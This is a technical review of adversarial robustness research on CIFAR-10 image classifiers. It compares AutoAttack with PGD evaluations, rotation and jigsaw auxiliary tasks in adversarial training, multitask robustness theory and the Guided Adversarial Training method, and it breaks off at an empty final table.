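Croce and Hein tested more than 50 networks from 35 papers. Of these networks, 49 were deterministic, meaning that the same image always gives the same output. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its original evaluation had used a PGD variant with 180 restarts. Thirteen of the 49 lost more than 10 points, and eight of those lost more than 30.

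The table gives five of the CIFAR-10 results, in per cent. The level-set defence is the one described above. Adversarial interpolation is a variant of adversarial training, and k-winners-take-all is a defence that makes the network's output discontinuous.

| Defence | Clean | Originally reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
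| TRADES | 84.92 | 56.43 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 |
| Level sets | 81.30 | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25 | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

FAB failed completely against the k-winners-take-all network, leaving its robust accuracy equal to its clean accuracy. Square Attack changed most of the network's correct predictions, and a longer run with more restarts reduced accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images. Square Attack is the weakest of the four attacks against ordinary adversarial training, but if it beats the gradient attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, as it did here, that is a strong sign of gradient masking.

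The result for adversarial interpolation is the most worrying for the rotation method. Adversarial interpolation uses a standard Wide Residual Network, the same family that Hendrycks and colleagues used, and only the training is unusual. Cross-entropy APGD overstated its robust accuracy by 35 points compared with the full AutoAttack test. The same comparison gives 0.7 points for ordinary adversarial training and 2.2 for TRADES.

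These figures show that the amount by which PGD overstates a network's accuracy depends on the training objective, which rotation prediction changes. The 5.6-point gain from rotation prediction could therefore shrink or grow under AutoAttack. Both networks need to be tested with AutoAttack, because subtracting a typical three points from each would assume that PGD overstates their accuracy equally.

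### Applying AutoAttack to a network with a rotation head

AutoAttack is straightforward to run on a network trained with an auxiliary head. It needs a function that takes an image and returns class logits, which the shared layers and the classification head provide. The rotation head plays no part in the prediction, so the evaluator can delete it first.

The remaining model is static, meaning that it does not optimise its weights or inputs at test time. It is also deterministic and has no discontinuous layer, so AutoAttack needs no modification. The same is true of networks trained on several pretext tasks or initialised from self-supervised pretraining. But if a defence uses the rotation head to repair images at test time, the attack has to account for the repair.

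There seems to be no published AutoAttack or Carlini–Wagner result for the 2019 rotation network. Hendrycks and colleagues published before AutoAttack existed, and the only attack they used besides PGD was SPSA.

Croce and Hein's results include a CIFAR-10 network listed under "Hendrycks et al., 2019", with 87.11% clean accuracy and 54.92% under AutoAttack. This network comes from *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, which is easy to confuse with the rotation paper because they have the same first author and very similar titles. The network was pretrained on human-made labels and has no rotation head, so its accuracy is not evidence about the self-supervised task.

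### Direct tests of joint rotation training

The best available evidence is an independent reimplementation by Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without rotation prediction and ran AutoAttack on the first 1,000 test images at ε = 8/255. The table below converts their reported error rates to robust accuracy.

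| Training | After the last epoch (%) | With early stopping (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 37.2 | 45.4 |
| Adversarial + rotation | 42.9 | 43.2 |
| Effect of rotation (points) | +5.7 | −2.2 |

These networks trained for 150 epochs, or passes through the training set. Early stopping means keeping the version of the network that did best under attack on a separate set of images, instead of the final version.

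After the last epoch, rotation prediction improved accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.7 points, almost exactly the gain that Hendrycks and colleagues measured under PGD. The benefit in this setting therefore did not come from testing with a weak attack. PGD-20 with ten restarts modestly overstated the robustness of the ordinary adversarially trained network, which scored 39.0%, 1.8 points more than under AutoAttack.

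But the gain disappears with early stopping. Ordinary adversarial training leads to robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images after a certain point but falls on new ones. By the last epoch, the ordinary network had 89.3% robust accuracy on training images and 37.2% on test images, compared with 55.0% and 42.9% for the rotation network. Rotation prediction prevented most of the overfitting, but early stopping prevented it with less computation and left the ordinary network slightly ahead.

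This fits the description of self-supervision as a regulariser, as does a measurement by Stutz and colleagues. They randomly changed the weights of each final network and recorded how much its loss under attack increased. The increase averaged 1.21 for the ordinary network and 0.33 for the rotation network. Across the methods they compared, networks less sensitive to such changes generally had a lower loss under attack.

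With 1,000 test images, the standard error of a difference between two accuracies is about 2.2 points, assuming independent samples. The 2.2-point deficit in the last column is therefore compatible with no difference. The 5.7-point gain is about two and a half standard errors, which is more convincing, but this calculation does not account for variation between training runs.

The reimplementation also differs from the original method. Stutz and colleagues split each batch in half, using one half for classification and the other for rotation. Each image in the rotation half appeared at a single random angle instead of all four, which Gidaris and colleagues had found much less effective, so this version may understate the method's benefit. But splitting the batch also halves the number of class-labelled images in it, which could slow overfitting on its own and so account for some of the 5.7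 points.

*Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compares jointly trained rotation networks with its own pretrained ones under PGD and under 12 further attacks not used to train either type. This comparison shows whether robustness carries over to unfamiliar attacks, but not whether PGD missed adversarial examples within the usual ℓ∞ budget.

On this evidence, the 2019 result depends more on the choice of baseline than on the choice of attack. A proper check would run AutoAttack on the original four-rotation method and an ordinary network, both trained with early stopping, using all 10,000 test images.

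### Standard evaluation in 2026

AutoAttack is still the standard test in 2026. The RobustBench leaderboard also lists the lowest known robust accuracy for each defence, because other attacks sometimes find errors that AutoAttack misses. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) built combinations of attacks automatically, repeatedly adding whichever attack broke the most further images per extra step. On 45 leading RobustBench defences, their combinations matched or beat earlier ones in all but one case, and in 29 cases they set a new lowest robust accuracy. An AutoAttack score can therefore still overestimate true robustness, though by much less than a PGD score.

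In newer work, some researchers object to measuring robustness at a single budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, look for the smallest change that fools the network on each image. They use the sizes of these changes to plot robust accuracy at every budget. The curves of two defences can cross, so the defence that is more robust at 8/255 may be less robust at another budget.

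The rotation network is slightly less accurate than ordinary adversarial training on clean images but more accurate under PGD-20 at 8/255, so their measured accuracy curves must cross at some perturbation size in between. A user who expects only very small perturbations might have no reason to prefer the rotation network.

However, minimum-norm ensembles do not yet replace AutoAttack for the usual ℓ∞ budgets. Scionis and colleagues tested their ensembles on 13 networks they had not used to build them. With 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack at its standard budget on five networks, and AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. Over the full curves, the ensembles did at least as well on ten. They contain only white-box gradient attacks, so they can miss the kind of gradient masking that Square Attack exposes.

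Minimum-norm ensembles let the user control the amount of computation, which is substantial. On one CIFAR-10 network with 44.1% robust accuracy, AutoAttack needed about 4,400 forward and backward passes per image, while PGD-20 needs 40. PGD therefore remains useful for checking progress during training, and AutoAttack can be reserved for the final networks.

Some defences need more than the standard test, and an adaptive attack is now normal practice for those with unusual parts at test time. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, adds a classifier that compares an image's features with class averages, some of which it recalculates from the current batch of images. Its output can jump after a tiny change to the input, which makes gradients unreliable. Wang's adaptive attack therefore combines AutoAttack with attacks on several smoother substitute networks, including the original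 classifier, and counts the worst result.

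## Deciding which images and losses to attack during training

Adding rotation prediction to adversarial training requires deciding which images to rotate, whether to attack the rotated ones, and which loss the attack should increase. Hendrycks and colleagues used one design and tested one alternative. Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon (2021) compared several designs on CIFAR-10 in *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness*, training each network once. In their 2022 workshop paper, *When does visual self-supervision aid adversarial training in improving adversarial robustness?*, they trained each design ten times and averaged the results.

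On average, rotation prediction did much worse than in the 2019 result. The best design raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points, and some designs lowered it.

### The designs and their losses

In the formulas below, x is an image and y its class. R(x) is x rotated by r, which is chosen at random from 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. A prime marks an image that PGD has altered.

| Design | Training loss |
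|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | L_class(x′, y) |
| Rotation as augmentation | L_class(R(x)′, y) |
| Rotated images replace the originals | L_class(R(x)′, y) + λ · L_rot(R(x)′, r) |
| Clean rotated copy | L_class(x′, y) + λ · L_rot(R(x), r) |
| Attacked rotated copy | L_class(x′, y) + λ · L_rot(R(x)′, r) |

If rotated images replace the originals, the network has to classify sideways and upside-down objects. Adding a rotated copy instead lets the network classify only upright images and use the copy only to predict rotation. The 2019 method also classifies only upright images, so it is closest to the variant with an attacked copy.

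The attack has a loss of its own, which PGD tries to increase. For the designs with an attacked copy, Kucer and colleagues give it as

L_attack = L_class(x, y) + w₁ · L_rot(R(x), r) + w₂ · L_class(R(x), y) + w₃ · L_rot(x, 0°)

In most experiments, w₂ and w₃ are zero. With w₁ above zero, PGD attacks the upright images through the classification loss and the copy through the rotation loss. Only one loss then acts on each image, and PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so by this formula the size of w₁ should make no difference.

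The formula is harder to follow for the design in which the attack uses only the classification loss. According to the text, both sets of images are attacked, but with all three weights at zero, no term depends on the rotated copy, so PGD would leave the copy with only its initial random noise. The code may have used the classification loss on the copy too, which would correspond to a positive w₂.

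The best-performing variant, with w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 0 and w₃ = 0.5, has a similar problem. In the formula, the extra term attacks the upright images through the rotation loss, but in the text it attacks the rotated copy through the classification loss. Anyone reproducing this variant should try both versions.

The designs also differ in how much computation they need. Ordinary adversarial training takes 11 forward-backward passes per image. A clean copy adds one, and a fully attacked copy brings the total to 22, half that of the full 2019 method.

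### Clean and robust accuracy over ten runs

Kucer and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks for 100 epochs at a budget of 8/255, with ten PGD steps per image. They measured robust accuracy with PGD-20 at the same budget, attacking only the classification loss. These are the averages on the CIFAR-10 test images:

| Design | Loss that the attack increases | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
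| Adversarial training alone | Classification | 85.16 | 46.00 |
| Rotation as augmentation | Classification | 72.54 | 40.68 |
| Rotated images replace the originals | Classification | 74.60 | 41.34 |
| Rotated images replace the originals | Both | 74.51 | 40.63 |
| Clean rotated copy | Classification | 86.49 | 43.59 |
| Attacked rotated copy | Classification | 85.90 | 46.23 |
| Attacked rotated copy | Both | 84.54 | 46.88 |
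| Best variant | Both, with the extra term | 85.15 | 46.94 |

Replacing the original images is clearly a mistake. It costs more than ten points of clean accuracy and about five points of robust accuracy, whether or not the network also predicts the rotation. (The clean-robust gap would hide this: it is 31.9 points with augmentation and 39.2 points for the baseline, which is better on both measures.)

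In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues tested rotation augmentation only on networks without adversarial training. The augmentation result provides most of that missing control by showing that training on rotated images with class labels alone also harms performance under attack. Adding rotated images to the upright ones might do less harm than replacing them.

Among the designs with a copy, attacking the copy with the classification loss alone raised clean accuracy by 0.74 points and barely changed robust accuracy. Attacking both losses raised robust accuracy by 0.88 points but lowered clean accuracy by 0.62. This gain of 1.4 points for each point lost is no better than that from raising β from 1 to 2 in TRADES. The best variant gained 0.94 points of robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy.

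### Attacking one loss or both

Kucer and colleagues conclude that attacking both losses is vital for robustness, and they say this contradicts the 2019 ablation, in which leaving rotation out of the attack made little difference. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because with an attacked copy, adding the rotation loss to the attack raised robust accuracy only from 46.23% to 46.88%. This 0.65-point difference is 2.7 standard errors, so it is probably real, but a researcher could fairly call the two results similar.

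In the preprint, attacking the second loss as well did not always help. Kucer and colleagues trained networks against ℓ2 attacks, which limit the overall length of the change to an image instead of the largest change to any one value. At a training budget of 0.5, robust accuracy was 66.18% when the attack used only the classification loss and 66.15% when it used both. Clean accuracy was 90.20% with the classification loss alone and 89.07% with both, so the simpler attack was the better choice at that budget. At twice that budget, attacking both losses did better by 1.6 points.

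Attacking both losses can even do serious harm. In *GAT*, Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with rotated images in place of the originals. Their training loss includes both clean and attacked images, and an algorithm adjusts the weights of the separate losses during training. They measured robust accuracy with ten-step PGD.

| Training | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
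|---|---|---|
| No rotation task | 74.49 | 39.09 |
| Rotation task, attack on classification only | 56.51 | 36.13 |
| Rotation task, attack on both | 44.90 | 24.80 |
| Rotation task, attack on rotation only | 86.03 | 12.22 |

Attacking both losses lowered robust accuracy by a further 11 points in this experiment. In the equivalent comparison by Kucer and colleagues, with replaced images, the drop was 0.7 points. One likely reason is that a single set of pixel changes has to attack both losses, so the network trains against weaker attacks on its classifications. With a separate copy, PGD can give each set of images its own changes. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 2019 method uses one set of changes for both losses and still performed well.

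The last row of the table shows that training against attacks on the rotation loss gives the classifier little protection. Kucer and colleagues also found that attacking only the rotation loss worked much worse than ordinary adversarial training. The attack therefore needs to include the classification loss, with or without other losses.

### The crossover with a clean copy

Leaving the rotated copy clean improves accuracy against small attacks but lowers it against larger ones. The next table gives the change in accuracy relative to ordinary adversarial training, in percentage points, calculated from ten-run averages. All networks were trained with an attack budget of 8/255, and only the budget of the test attack varies.

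| Test budget | Clean copy | Attacked copy, classification loss | Attacked copy, both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.33 | +0.74 | −0.62 |
| 3/255 | +0.43 | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| 4/255 | −0.12 | +1.06 | +0.21 |
| 6/255 | −1.55 | +0.59 | +0.54 |
| 8/255 | −2.41 | +0.23 | +0.88 |
| 10/255 | −2.80 | −0.07 | +0.97 |

The clean copy stops helping at a perturbation size between 3/255 and 4/255, less than half the training budget. Kucer and colleagues say it helps up to the training budget, which fits their earlier single run, where the crossover came between 7/255 and 8/255, but not their averages. At 8/255, the clean copy lowers accuracy by 2.4 points, about seven standard errors, which is too much for variation between training runs to explain.

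The ℓ2 networks show the same pattern. A clean copy raised accuracy by 1.6 points on unmodified images but lowered it by 2.3 points under attacks at the training budget and by 5.3 points at twice that budget.

Part of the explanation is that a network can predict the rotation of a clean image from features that an attacker could easily disturb, and the rotation loss on clean images does not discourage it from relying on them. The rotation task then pulls the shared layers towards features that work well on clean images, as ordinary training does.

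Batch normalisation may add to the problem. A batch normalisation layer rescales each feature by its mean and spread across a batch of images, and keeps running averages of both for test time. Clean and attacked images have different feature statistics, so mixing them produces averages that suit neither. Xie and Yuille (2019) tested this on ImageNet in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*. A network trained on both clean and attacked images reached 20.9% robust accuracy, compared with 39.2% for one trained only on attacked images. Training on both kinds of image with separate normalisation layers for each raised robust accuracy to 38.3%.

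The effect also appears on CIFAR-10. In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) trained a ResNet-18 to classify clean and attacked images while keeping its features similar for both. Separate normalisation layers raised its clean accuracy from 82.93% to 84.35% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.50% to 47.96%. On a larger Wide Residual Network, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by more than six points.

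In both of these experiments the clean images had class labels, whereas the clean copy in the rotation method has only rotation labels, so the effect may differ in size. Kucer and colleagues did not test separate normalisation, but it is easy to try and might keep the higher clean accuracy that comes from adding a clean copy while avoiding the loss of robustness.

The designs rank much the same way on CIFAR-10-C, the set of test images with ordinary damage such as noise and blur. Without an attack, average accuracy was 78.36% for ordinary adversarial training, 80.23% with a clean copy, 79.15% with a copy attacked through the classification loss, and 76.52% when the attack used both losses. But when Kucer and colleagues also attacked the damaged images, attacking both losses in training raised robust accuracy from 32.20% to 36.22%.

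### How much weight to give the rotation loss

Kucer and colleagues varied the auxiliary weight λ for the clean copy, with one training run for each value.

| λ | Clean (%) | Robust at 3/255 (%) | Robust at 8/255 (%) | Robust at 10/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.46 | 72.09 | 44.69 | 34.60 |
| 0.25 | 86.31 | 73.62 | 44.33 | 33.98 |
| 0.5 | 86.59 | 73.69 | 44.51 | 33.89 |
| 1 | 85.04 | 71.34 | 41.59 | 31.36 |
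| 2 | 82.03 | 68.09 | 38.70 | 27.96 |

Weights of 0.25 and 0.5 give almost identical results. At weights of 1 or more, the rotation task competes with classification and accuracy falls at every budget, including on clean images. According to the paper's text, larger weights bring larger benefits at small budgets, but that holds only up to 0.5.

The sweep only loosely supports the value of 0.5 that Hendrycks and colleagues chose, because it covers only the clean copy. A heavier weight might do less harm when the copy is attacked, since the rotation task would then also reward stable features. It is also unclear which images the sweep used, because its caption refers to validation images but the rows for 0 and 0.5 are identical to test results in the preprint. If the researchers chose λ on the test images, the results for the chosen value will be slightly too good.

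### One run against ten

In the preprint, attacking both losses raised robust accuracy from 44.69% to 48.11%, a gain of 3.42 points. Over ten runs, the average gain was 0.88 points.

The standard deviation between runs was 0.79 points for ordinary adversarial training and 0.54 for the rotation design. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is therefore

√(0.79²/10 + 0.54²/10) = 0.30 points

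The gain of 0.88 points is 2.9 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.5. Rotation prediction probably does help in this design, but a gain as large as the single-run figure is very unlikely. The interval accounts only for the randomness of training, not for the choice of these 10,000 test images or for Kucer and colleagues having tried several designs, of which this was one of the best.

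A single comparison can establish little with standard deviations this large. If a researcher trains each network once, the measured difference has a standard deviation of √(0.79² + 0.54²) = 0.96 points. With a true gain of 0.88 points, about 95% of such comparisons would give a result between −1.0 and +2.8, and in a sizeable minority rotation prediction would appear to make the network worse.

The preprint's gain of 3.42 points is outside even that range. Its baseline was 1.3 points below the ten-run average and its rotation network 1.2 points above, so both differences enlarged the gain. Some of this may come from reporting the best of several settings. The training may also have changed between the two versions. In the preprint, replacing the original images gave 36.60% robust accuracy, while the ten-run averages for that design are 40.63% and 41.34%. Chance can hardly explain a gap of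 at least four points when the standard deviations are about half a point.

Results from other training methods can vary less between runs. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) reports six runs of a ResNet-18 trained with a different adversarial method. Accuracy under PGD-100 ranged from 51.70% to 52.35%, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Researchers therefore have to repeat their own experiments to estimate the error, rather than use an estimate from someone else's.

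### Other networks and CIFAR-100

Kucer and colleagues also compared ordinary adversarial training with the both-losses design on other networks and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The two ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 in this comparison are the single-run figures from the preprint, and the results for the other networks also appear to come from one run each.

| Network and images | Clean, without → with rotation (%) | Robust, without → with rotation (%) | Robust gain (points) |
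|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 76.84 → 75.87 | 43.58 → 44.35 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.46 → 84.61 | 44.69 → 48.11 | 3.42 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 86.04 → 86.03 | 45.83 → 47.94 | 2.11 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 84.85 → 82.97 | 46.00 → 48.10 | 2.10 |
| WRN-40-2, CIFAR-10 | 83.56 → 83.01 | 46.43 → 48.42 | 1.99 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 60.99 → 60.09 | 24.20 → 26.01 | 1.81 |

Robust accuracy rose in every case, which is stronger evidence than any single figure. Clean accuracy fell in every case, though by only 0.01 points for ResNet-34. The researchers developed the design on ResNet-18. The other four networks gained an average of 1.7 points in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, somewhat more than the ten-run average for ResNet-18, so a true gain of one to two points under PGD-20 seems a reasonable estimate for this method.

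Hendrycks and colleagues reported that WRN-40-2 gained 5.6 points of robust accuracy, from 44.8% for the baseline to 50.4% for the rotation network. Here it gained 2.0 points, from 46.4% to 48.4%. The stronger baseline accounts for 1.6 points of the 3.6-point shortfall, and the weaker rotation network accounts for the other 2.0.

### Possible reasons for the smaller gain

The rotation network could be weaker because Kucer and colleagues pick one rotation at random for each image instead of using all four. Gidaris and colleagues had found this much less effective. It also gives the rotation head a quarter as many examples per batch, so each update to the shared layers is noisier.

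Averaging is a less convincing explanation. Kucer and colleagues average the rotation loss over images and say the 2019 method does not. The 2019 formula does average over the four rotations, so any difference would have to be in the code. If the code summed the four losses instead, a weight of 0.5 would act like a weight of 2. A weight of 2 did badly in the sweep above, although that sweep used clean copies.

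How the final network is chosen may matter more. Kucer and colleagues held out 15% of the training images and kept the model with the highest clean accuracy on them. Clean and robust accuracy can peak at different points in training, so this rule may miss a more robust version of either network. It could also explain some of the variation between runs, if small differences in clean accuracy determine which stage of training the chosen model comes from. Choosing by robust accuracy on the held-out images would be better when robustness is the aim.

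The gain from rotation prediction also depends on how the baseline was trained. Stutz and colleagues found that rotation prediction added 5.7 points when ordinary adversarial training had badly overfitted, and nothing when early stopping had prevented the overfitting. Their overfitted baseline scored 39.0% under PGD, against 46.0% for the ResNet-18 average here. The networks and attacks differ slightly, but the comparison suggests that the ResNet-18 baseline had much less overfitting for the rotation task to correct, which is consistent with a gain of about one point, between their two results.

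Kucer and colleagues measured all their robust accuracies with PGD-20, and the gain of 0.88 points may not survive a stronger attack. Croce and Hein's results for ordinary adversarial training and TRADES show that a cross-entropy attack can overstate one method's accuracy by over 0.88 points more than another's.

Xie and Yuille found that networks trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images kept losing accuracy as the number of PGD steps rose from 10 to 2,000, while accuracy levelled off for the network trained only on attacked images. PGD-20 may therefore understate the damage from including a clean rotated copy in training.

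The only AutoAttack comparison from these experiments is discouraging, though it concerns the inferior design with replaced images. Ghamizi and colleagues measured 27.01% accuracy under AutoAttack without the rotation task and 13.82% with it. The rotation network trailed by 13 points in this test, compared with 3 points under ten steps of PGD.

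## Choosing pretext tasks and balancing them against classification

If another auxiliary task raises robust accuracy as much as rotation prediction does, the benefit can't depend on anything specific to orientation. Kucer and colleagues tested this by replacing rotation prediction with the jigsaw task, in which the network predicts how an image's tiles were shuffled.

They trained one ResNet-18 per task on CIFAR-10. The rotation network is the single-run network from the previous section, which uses a separate attacked copy and an attack on both losses.

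| Second task | Clean (%) | Robust at 3/255 (%) | Robust at 8/255 (%) | Robust at 10/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.46 | 72.09 | 44.69 | 34.60 |
| Rotation | 84.61 | 73.33 | 48.11 | 38.76 |
| Jigsaw | 83.90 | 72.39 | 47.57 | 37.66 |

At 8/255, the jigsaw task raised robust accuracy by 2.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6, compared with 3.4 and 0.9 for rotation. Kucer and colleagues conclude that there is nothing special about rotation. Rotation's 0.5-point advantage in robust accuracy is well within the variation between single runs.

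Both gains are probably overstated, because the single-run baseline was unusually low. The jigsaw network beat the baseline's ten-run average by 1.6 points. The later workshop paper by Kucer and colleagues reprints the jigsaw result without repeating the run, so the best guess is that the jigsaw task, like rotation, adds about a point.

### A theory of why extra tasks might help

*Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical reason to expect almost any extra task to help, provided it differs enough from the others. The paper defines a network's vulnerability as the largest change in its loss that an attacker can cause within the budget, averaged over images. For a small budget, this is roughly the budget multiplied by the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the image.

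Suppose an attacker tries to increase the average of M task losses. The gradient of that average is the average of the M separate gradients, r₁ to r_M. If these point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, because a pixel change that raises one loss may lower another. Mao and colleagues assume that the gradients have an average of zero and the same typical size. The vulnerability is then proportional to

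√[ (1 + (2/M) · Σ Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ) / Cov(rᵢ, rᵢ)) / M ], summed over all pairs of tasks

The covariance Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ) measures how far two gradients tend to point the same way, and dividing by Cov(rᵢ, rᵢ) turns it into a correlation. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, the sum has M(M − 1)/2 equal terms and the formula simplifies to

√[ (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M ]

The table gives its value for uncorrelated, moderately correlated and highly correlated tasks.

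| Tasks under attack (M) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.95 |

Four uncorrelated tasks halve the vulnerability, but ten highly correlated ones reduce it by only 5%.

### Attackers who ignore the auxiliary head

In this theory, M is the number of tasks under attack, not the number the network has learned. An attacker who wants a classifier to mistake a horse for a deer has no reason to fool its rotation head as well, so M is 1 and the formula gives 1 however many heads the network has. The theory therefore doesn't cover the case that matters for robust accuracy. Training on a second task could still help if it made the classification gradient smaller, but the derivation doesn't imply that it would.

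The theory is more relevant to the attacks used in training. Interference between the two gradients would help explain why attacking both losses worked so badly when rotated images replaced the originals.

For attacks on a single task, Mao and colleagues rely on experiments with Taskonomy, a collection of indoor photographs labeled for tasks such as depth estimation and edge detection. They paired each of 11 main tasks with each of the other ten, without adversarial training, and attacked only the main task, using 50-step PGD with a perturbation budget of four levels. The second task improved the main task's performance under attack in 90 of the 110 pairs. Reconstructing the input image, a task whose labels come from the image itself, helped nine of the ten main tasks it was paired with.

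That count is weaker evidence than it appears, because Mao and colleagues tried auxiliary weights of 0.1 and 0.01 for each pair and kept the more robust network. Even if the second task had no effect, the better of two runs would beat a single baseline run two thirds of the time, or in about 73 of 110 pairs.

They also tried adversarial training on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, where the main task was to label every pixel. Adding depth estimation, image reconstruction or both raised the overlap between predicted and true regions by up to 2.4 points under attack, and by more than a point on clean images. But for these networks their algorithm goes through each batch twice, first attacking the main task alone and then all the tasks together. The networks with extra tasks therefore get twice as many attacked images and weight updates per epoch as the baseline, which could account for some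 of the gain.

### A false sense of robustness

In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021) tested the claim more widely, with 935 combinations of the same 11 Taskonomy tasks. Their basic attack was 25-step PGD at 8/255 against networks without adversarial training. They measured relative vulnerability, which is the increase in a task's error under attack divided by its clean error. A value of 1 means the attack doubles the error.

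Extra tasks helped against ℓ2 attacks, the setting in which Mao and colleagues derived their formula. The benefit was unreliable against ℓ∞ attacks, at perturbation budgets above 4/255, and in larger networks. With ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, 80% of the two-task networks were more vulnerable to an attack on one task than networks trained on that task alone.

The effect also depended on the main task. With a second task, the vulnerability of segmentation, which labels every pixel, rose from 0.82 to between 0.86 and 0.97, while that of edge detection fell from 22.57 to between 12.93 and 19.29. Across the 20 pairs formed from five of the tasks, the second task helped in 11 and hurt in nine, so this evidence suggests that adding a task without testing it is about as likely to hurt as to help.

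The weights on the task losses produced a more misleading result. Ghamizi and colleagues replaced equal weights with ones that earlier researchers had tuned for performance on clean images, and all 20 pairs then looked less vulnerable to PGD. They attacked the same networks with Auto-PGD, the adjustable-step attack used in AutoAttack, and with an attack of their own that rebalances the task gradients at every step. These are the results for depth estimation with segmentation as the second task:

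| Attack | Vulnerability, equal weights | Vulnerability, tuned weights |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.74 | 1.25 |
| Auto-PGD | 17.17 | 18.27 |
| Rebalancing attack | 12.86 | 12.66 |

The tuned weights had made PGD fail without making the network more robust. This is the gradient masking described earlier, which is why Ghamizi and colleagues warn that blindly adding or weighting tasks gives a false sense of robustness. Tuning the auxiliary weight λ by accuracy under PGD alone could cause the same problem.

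Ghamizi and colleagues argue that the vulnerability of each task matters more than the number of tasks. They prove that, with equal weights, adding a task to those under attack increases the joint vulnerability by at most

ε · (average gradient size of the new task + largest average gradient size among the existing tasks)

This limit doesn't depend on the number of existing tasks. But it is only an upper limit, so it can't show that a vulnerable task does harm, and it again concerns attacks on several tasks at once.

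They advise choosing tasks with tests that need little compute. Vulnerability in a ResNet-18 predicted vulnerability in a ResNet-50 with a correlation of 0.94. Performance on clean images predicted robustness even better, at 0.98, but relying on it is risky with adversarial training. Among the rotation designs with a separate copy that Kucer and colleagues tested, leaving the copy clean gave the highest clean accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy at 8/255.

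### How Guided Adversarial Training works

Guided Adversarial Training, or GAT, is the method behind the replaced-image results in the previous section. Ghamizi and colleagues designed it to choose the loss weights automatically during adversarial training. It works as follows:

1. Add an output head for each auxiliary task to the last shared layer.
2. Transform each batch as the pretext task requires, for example by rotating the images. The transformed images replace the originals.
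3. Attack the batch with ten PGD steps at 8/255, using only the classification loss.
4. Compute every task's loss on both the clean and the attacked images, and add a penalty that compares the tasks' gradients.
5. Choose a weight for each loss and update the network.
6. Disable the extra heads after training.

For two tasks with gradients g₁ and g₂ at an angle φ, the penalty in step 4 is

(1 − cos²φ) · ‖g₁ − g₂‖² / ‖g₁ + g₂‖²

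If the gradients are equally long, the penalty simplifies to (1 − cos φ)², which is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles, and close to 4 when they are almost opposite. The penalty therefore pushes the tasks' gradients to align, whereas the theory of Mao and colleagues favours tasks with unrelated gradients. These ideas need not conflict, since the theory concerns attacks on all tasks and GAT defends only one.

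Ghamizi and colleagues chose this penalty, which they call a curvature measure, because it correlated at −0.86 with robust accuracy across adversarially trained networks. They don't specify in their definition whether the gradients are taken with respect to the image or the network's weights, so anyone reproducing the method should check the code.

The weights in step 5 come from the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). It looks for non-negative weights αᵢ that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible:

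min over α of ‖ Σ αᵢ ∇θ lᵢ ‖²

Here lᵢ is the i-th loss and θ the shared weights of the network. If two losses have gradients at right angles, of lengths 1 and 3, and get weights α and 1 − α, the squared length of the combined gradient is α² + 9(1 − α)². This is smallest at α = 0.9, so the loss with the shorter gradient gets the larger weight, and a small training step lowers both losses by the same amount. If no step can lower every loss at once, the shortest combined gradient is zero and training has reached a compromise between the tasks.

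This rule treats all the losses as equally important, although only classification matters in the end. A pretext loss with a small gradient can get most of the weight.

### What the 56.21% figure measures

Ghamizi and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 with two auxiliary tasks reached 56.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD at 8/255. The network had to predict the image's rotation and whether it showed an animal or a vehicle. The second task is not self-supervised, because its labels are derived from the human-made class labels. The preprint gives neither clean accuracy nor an AutoAttack score for this network, so the figure can't support a claim about the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

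| Auxiliary tasks | Clean (%) | PGD, ten steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
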